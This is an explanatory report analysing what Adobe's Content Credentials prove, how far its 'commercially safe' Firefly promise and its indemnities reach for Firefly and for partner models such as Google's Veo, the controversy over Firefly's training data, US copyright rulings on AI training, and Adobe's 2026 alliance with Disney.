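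The HTTPS comparison is useful mostly because it shows that Content Credentials lack an automatic check. A browser checks a website's certificate for the shopper and warns of a problem. Social platforms would have to do the same for Content Credentials, but in the Post's test they deleted the credentials instead. Shoppers also had money at stake, whereas someone watching a funny or infuriating video has little reason to check it. The food comparison has a similar weakness, because shops leave the labels on the packets they sell.

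Patel's objection is strong on elections, but it matters less for the promise about model names. Clients, lawyers and broadcasters have the most reason to read those names, and they can ask for the original file and be paid to examine it even if the public is indifferent. They do need Adobe to put the name in the manifest and show it clearly, which Adobe can do without waiting for consumers or platforms to change.

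### What the signature proves

A valid credential is good evidence of which company's software signed the file and that nobody has changed the signed material since. The Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion* (2024) explains that the signature comes from the software's vendor, which for the Veo clip is Adobe. If the manifest names Veo, that is Adobe's statement about where it sent the request. The statement is fairly reliable because Adobe ran the service that sent the request.

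Under C2PA's guiding principles, the specification should provide a way to check that assertions are well formed, untampered with and attached to the right file, but it should not rate the provenance data as "good" or "bad". A manifest could therefore be valid even if the model it names was trained on pirated films.

The signature cannot prove that Google had permission to use its training data or that the four-second clip infringes nobody's rights. Even a model trained on licensed footage could produce something too close to a protected character. In the fact sheet, Adobe leaves testing for harm and bias to the model's owner and says it "does not validate the partner's attestations".

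A missing credential proves even less, because platforms still strip credentials. A film without one may simply have been downloaded from social media. Adobe hoped in its case study that a missing credential would be a reason to take a second look once credentials were everywhere.

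## What "commercially safe" covers when the model is not Adobe's

Adobe uses "commercially safe" to cover both the way it designed Firefly and the separate legal protection it sells to some customers. In a legal FAQ for enterprise customers, Adobe (2024) said it had designed Firefly to reduce the risk of problems such as copyright or brand infringement. It trained the models on licensed content, such as its stock library, and on public-domain work. Some customers could also buy an indemnity, a contractual promise that Adobe would bear the legal costs if someone claimed that a Firefly output infringed their rights.

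Adobe's customers don't always get both licensed training data and an indemnity. An individual who uses Firefly gets a model trained on licensed data but no indemnity. Since May 2026, some businesses have had an indemnity for models from Google and OpenAI, although Adobe makes no promise about how those companies trained them.

### What Adobe trained Firefly on

On 12 April 2024, three days before the Premiere Pro preview, Bloomberg reported that Firefly's training data included images from rival generators such as Midjourney. The Star reprinted the report as *Adobe’s ‘ethical’ Firefly AI was trained on Midjourney images* (2024). Adobe said about 5% of the training images were AI-generated. Its stock library held about 57 million images tagged as AI-generated, or 14% of the total.

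Adobe at first planned to leave AI-generated images out of Firefly's training data. In June 2023 Raúl Cerón, who worked with Adobe Stock's contributors, wrote on Discord that the finished version of Firefly would be trained on a new database without them. By the public release that September, Adobe had decided to include them. It paid a bonus to the contributors whose work it had used, including some who had submitted AI images.

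Adobe replied that it moderates every submission to keep out other people's intellectual property, recognisable characters and artists' names. It also told Axios that it couldn't practically determine whether a given image used generative AI, because people now use it at many stages of making a picture. That is reasonable for a lightly edited photograph, but contributors had to tag images they had generated, and Adobe could evidently identify enough of them to produce the 5% estimate. The moderation claim is also disputed. Creative Bloq quoted a social media post alleging that many of the AI images still had artists' names in their metadata, left over from the prompts.

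The disclosure hurts Adobe's ethical claim more than its legal one. Rebecca Tushnet, a Harvard professor who specialises in copyright and advertising law, told Bloomberg that the AI images probably didn't make Firefly less commercially safe, but undermined the idea that it was unique. Adobe had permission from the people who uploaded the pictures but not from the artists whose work Midjourney had scraped, and Firefly may have learned indirectly from that work. The 5% figure dates from 2024, so it may not hold for Adobe's newer models.

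### Which Firefly customers have an indemnity

Adobe's generative AI terms, which took effect on 23 April (Adobe, 2026), give the Firefly indemnity only to business customers on certain Creative Cloud plans. If someone claims that a Firefly output directly infringes their copyright, trademark, publicity or privacy rights, Adobe will defend the customer and pay any damages or agreed settlement. But Adobe limits its total liability to US$10,000 per output or claim, and legal fees alone can be many times that in a copyright case that reaches trial.

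Large companies sign different contracts with a much higher limit on indemnities. Adobe's *General Terms* (2024) set that limit at US$3 million or twice the customer's fees, whichever is greater. A new version of the terms took effect in October 2025, according to Adobe's *Enterprise Licensing Overview*, so a current contract may have a different limit. Customers who buy enterprise Firefly coverage are also covered for patent claims (Adobe, 2024).

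Both kinds of contract exclude claims that arise from changing an output or combining it with other material. Suppose a designer generates a plain mug with Firefly and then adds a rival's logo in Photoshop. Adobe owes nothing if the rival sues over the logo, but it should still be responsible if the mug itself copies somebody's design, because that claim doesn't arise from the edit.

Adobe also limits the indemnity to listed features. Adobe's *Eligible Firefly Features* (2025) includes Generative Extend from 31 March 2025 and Text to Video from 24 April 2025. It excludes beta features and anything identified in the interface as running on a model Adobe did not train.

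### Partner models "solely as a convenience"

In the April 2026 terms, Adobe offers partner models "solely as a convenience" and treats them as third-party services. The general terms of use that Adobe (2025) published in October make the use of such services a matter between the customer and the company that provides them. Adobe does not warrant that outputs are free of infringement, and it limits its liability to US$100 or three months' fees, whichever is greater.

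The same terms require customers to indemnify Adobe against claims arising from their content, which includes anything they generate. A freelancer who makes a clip with a partner model or with Firefly could therefore have to pay Adobe's lawyers as well as their own.

Enterprise customers are in a similar position unless they have extra coverage. Adobe's licensing terms for generative features (Adobe, 2026) make the customer "solely responsible" for using an output and for ensuring that the use is lawful. In the FAQ for Premiere's Generative Media Tool, Adobe tells users that they must decide whether a partner model suits their project. This puts into practice Narayen's 2024 remark that customers had offered to take the responsibility, but the terms also apply to customers who never offered.

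A company that already has an indemnity in its own contract with Google or OpenAI probably can't rely on it inside Premiere, because such contracts do not carry over.

### The 2026 supplement

Adobe's *Creative Partner Model Supplemental Coverage* (2026) extends coverage to some partner models for some businesses. Adobe's *Creative Partner Models Overview* (2026), in effect since 8 May, limits the coverage to image and video models from Google and OpenAI, and excludes previews and betas. An editor in Premiere could have coverage for a clip from Google's Veo but not for one from Kling, Luma or ByteDance's Seedance. OpenAI's video models are eligible, but Adobe withdrew Sora 2 eleven weeks after the coverage began.

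The supplement applies to current customers of Creative Cloud Edition 4 with Premium Stock, and to other customers whose licence links to Adobe's overview page. Eligible licences include the one for Express and Firefly. For Acrobat Studio and GenStudio, the supplement covers only outputs made through their Express component.

Even for listed models, the promise is narrower than the one Adobe makes for Firefly.

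| | Enterprise coverage for Firefly | Supplement for partner models |
|---|---|---|
| Rights covered | Patent, copyright, trademark, publicity, privacy | Patent, copyright, moral rights or similar rights, trade secrets |
| What the customer must face | A third-party claim | A formal proceeding in a court or government tribunal |
| Edited outputs | Excludes claims that arise from the edit | Covers claims about "unmodified" output |
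| Customer's prompts and files | Excludes images or other non-text material that would infringe by itself | Excludes claims that arise from any input, including text |
| Customer's knowledge | No specific exclusion | Excludes outputs the customer knew, or should have known, were likely to infringe |

The missing rights could matter a great deal in advertising. If a Veo clip looks like a living actor, the supplement doesn't cover the actor's publicity claim, though the same claim over a Firefly clip could be covered. The supplement also requires a formal proceeding, so a customer who gets a threatening letter and settles quickly would probably have to pay the whole settlement.

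The word "unmodified" creates the most uncertainty for video editors, who trim and colour-correct almost everything. Adobe could argue that a trimmed Veo clip no longer qualifies for coverage. A customer sued over a character in the clip could answer that the character was already there when Veo produced it. The wording allows both readings, but the customer's seems more sensible, since otherwise the coverage would be nearly useless in an editing program.

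The exclusion for inputs is also broad, covering both the written prompt and any frames sampled from the surrounding footage. If an editor asks for a creature from a famous film, Adobe has good grounds to refuse to pay. It would have a weaker case if the prompt were only "a friendly blue monster" and Veo generated a lookalike.

Adobe also excludes claims that arise from:

- combining the output with other material
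- breaking the agreement
- using the output in trade in a way that violates someone's trademark
- training or customising a model with the customer's own data
- continuing to use an output after Adobe has told the customer to stop
- disabling or bypassing safety filters.

The supplement sets no financial cap of its own, so the cap in the general enterprise terms presumably applies. Under the 2024 version of those terms, the customer must also report a claim promptly, let Adobe control the defence and settlement, and make no admissions without Adobe's consent.

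Adobe has not explained why it covers only Google's and OpenAI's models. It may have obtained similar promises from those two companies, which would let it recover some of the cost.

### Who pays if someone sues over one clip

Suppose an editor puts a four-second Veo clip in an online advertisement, and an animation studio sues because a creature in the clip closely resembles one of its characters. The studio wins $200,000 for copyright infringement, and the defence costs another $300,000.

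An individual subscriber would owe the full $500,000. If the studio had sued Adobe too, Adobe could ask the subscriber to cover its costs. The subscriber might have a claim against Google, depending on Google's terms.

A business without the supplement would also pay the full amount. Buying the Firefly indemnity would not help, because it excludes partner models.

A business with the supplement could expect Adobe to run the defence and pay the $500,000, which is well below the $3 million ceiling in the 2024 terms. But the business would have to pay if the clip had come from Kling, and probably also if the editor had typed the character's name into the prompt. The business would also be responsible for any trademark claim the studio added.

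If the image had been made with Firefly instead, the individual would still pay everything. A small business under the April 2026 terms would get at most $10,000 from Adobe, and only on an eligible plan. A large company with Firefly coverage would get the most protection, including for the trademark claim. For a freelancer, the practical benefit of Firefly is a lower chance of being sued, if its training data does make close copies less likely.

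### Customers' own content

Adobe separately promises not to train generative models on customers' content. Its general terms make exceptions for work submitted to Adobe Stock and for custom models that a customer requests. In the Premiere FAQ, Adobe extends the promise to partner models, which it offers only if the developer or hosting company agrees by contract not to train on prompts and uploads.

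This is valuable to a studio that might otherwise worry about footage from an unreleased film turning up in a rival's output. It does not apply to the material a partner used to build its model.

The promise also depends on how the customer accesses the model. On a help page for Firefly Creative Production for Enterprise, a system for producing marketing material in volume, Adobe warns that different provider terms apply when a company connects an outside model with its own account key.

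In July 2026, Adobe was still reviewing some of Premiere's partner models for business use, so the customers with the least legal protection could choose from the most models. Adobe described the reviews only as a way to enable the models "responsibly", so they may have covered data security or contracts as well as copyright.

### Creative Bloq's objection and Adobe's reply

In July 2025, after Adobe added more partner models to the Firefly app, Tom May questioned in Creative Bloq whether Adobe's "commercially safe" promise still held. He pointed out that the partners had not made Adobe's commitments about training data. He described Runway as deliberately vague about its sources and said Google had scraped enormous amounts of web content. He argued that Adobe became "merely a middleman" when a customer chose a partner's model.

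An Adobe spokesperson replied that the promise applied to Firefly models and that the Firefly app was separate. The spokesperson also cited Content Credentials and said that customers used Firefly models for production. May accepted that the strategy made business sense but doubted that most people would notice the difference between an app and a family of models with the same name.

Adobe's distinction is accurate, and its contracts follow it. But the company has since made the Firefly name harder to interpret by using it for products that include other companies' models. Adobe (2025) announced in October that Firefly Creative Production for Enterprise includes models from Google and OpenAI, and that Firefly Foundry can customise Google's models.

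Ian Dean returned to the problem in Creative Bloq's *Is Adobe Firefly still a safe AI model*, published on 15 November 2026. He acknowledged that Adobe's documentation explains the difference, but wanted it to be much clearer when users generate content. "A Firefly badge isn't necessarily the same as a Firefly guarantee," he wrote. He also pointed out that, even with Firefly itself, a licence settles whether Adobe was allowed to use a picture, but not whether an output looks too much like somebody's work.

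The 2026 supplement addresses part of this criticism. When an employee of an agency with the right contract uses Veo, Adobe is no longer merely a middleman, because it has accepted some of the financial risk. The supplement does not help the freelancers who make up much of Creative Bloq's audience, and it cannot change how Google trained Veo. It may even add to the confusion, since customers now have to know the model, its release status and the licence terms to work out whether Adobe will pay. A short notice beside the model menu, stating whether the user's plan covers the selected model, would resolve most of Dean's complaint.

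### Where the US courts stand

Narayen expected the courts to rule on whether companies can train AI models on copyrighted work without permission, but by late 2026 they had only partly settled this. The main question is whether such training counts as fair use, the US rule that allows some copying without a licence.

According to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026), two California judges ruled for AI companies on fair use in June 2025, though one said such copying would often be illegal. Anthropic then paid $1.5 billion to settle separate claims over pirated books. On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had used Westlaw's summaries of legal cases to build a competing search tool. The court distinguished that tool from generative AI, so its decision does not settle the matter for generative models such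 as Veo or Kling. Lawsuits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending in November.

Even a clear win for the AI companies would not protect an editor whose clip copies a particular character. A court can find that a company trained its model lawfully and still find that one of its outputs infringes.

### Disney's custom models

On 9 November 2026 Adobe (2026) announced a multi-year alliance with Disney, which will use Firefly Foundry to build private models based on Disney's characters, settings and visual styles. Disney's theme park designers are already experimenting with one that turns rough sketches into finished concept art. Its film studios will explore custom models for visual effects and other post-production work. Adobe described the outputs as "commercially safe" and ready for production.

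The deal is good evidence that at least one large studio wants more control than a general-purpose model offers. In April 2024 Belsky had told Axios that he expected growth in versions of Firefly trained on a company's own characters and style. Disney has unusually strong reasons to want this, because it owns a huge archive and needs its characters to look right. A small agency has no such archive and probably couldn't pay for a custom model.

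The Disney deal is weaker evidence of demand for Adobe's licensed training data. Foundry can also work with Google's models, so a customer may choose it for the customisation alone, and which base model Disney is using is unclear. Disney had also been willing to work with OpenAI. It announced a $1 billion investment in the company in December 2025, but the deal collapsed when OpenAI closed Sora (Lang, 2026, *Disney, Adobe Partner On AI Tools To Automate Concept Art*). Adobe is plainly selling both its own licensed-data models and access to other companies' models, since it expanded its partnership with Google the day after the Disney announcement (Stout, *Adobe Disney AI alliance and Google partnership*).

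Joe Foley reported in Creative Bloq's *Disney's AI deal with Adobe is raising eyebrows* that the agreement focuses on Disney's internal work rather than finished content. The deal is therefore a weaker test of "commercially safe" than Adobe's wording suggests, because concept art that stays inside the company is unlikely to provoke a lawsuit.

The main objections to the deal concern jobs. Lang contrasted Disney's spending on automation with its layoffs and cost-cutting, and The A.V. Club's *Disney picks Adobe as its new AI and price-hike partner* suggested that the technology could help replace the people Disney lays off. Disney and Adobe present the models as "human-centered and artist-led" (quoted in Manfredi, 2026, *Disney, Adobe Launch Strategic Partnership to Advance AI-Powered Storytelling*). Kyle Laughlin, who leads research and development for Disney's theme park designers, said the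 tools let them spend more time on creative details. Disney could use the time it saves to develop more ideas or to employ fewer artists. Licensed training data doesn't protect those artists' jobs, because Disney could still decide it needs fewer of them even if it owns every drawing in the training set.
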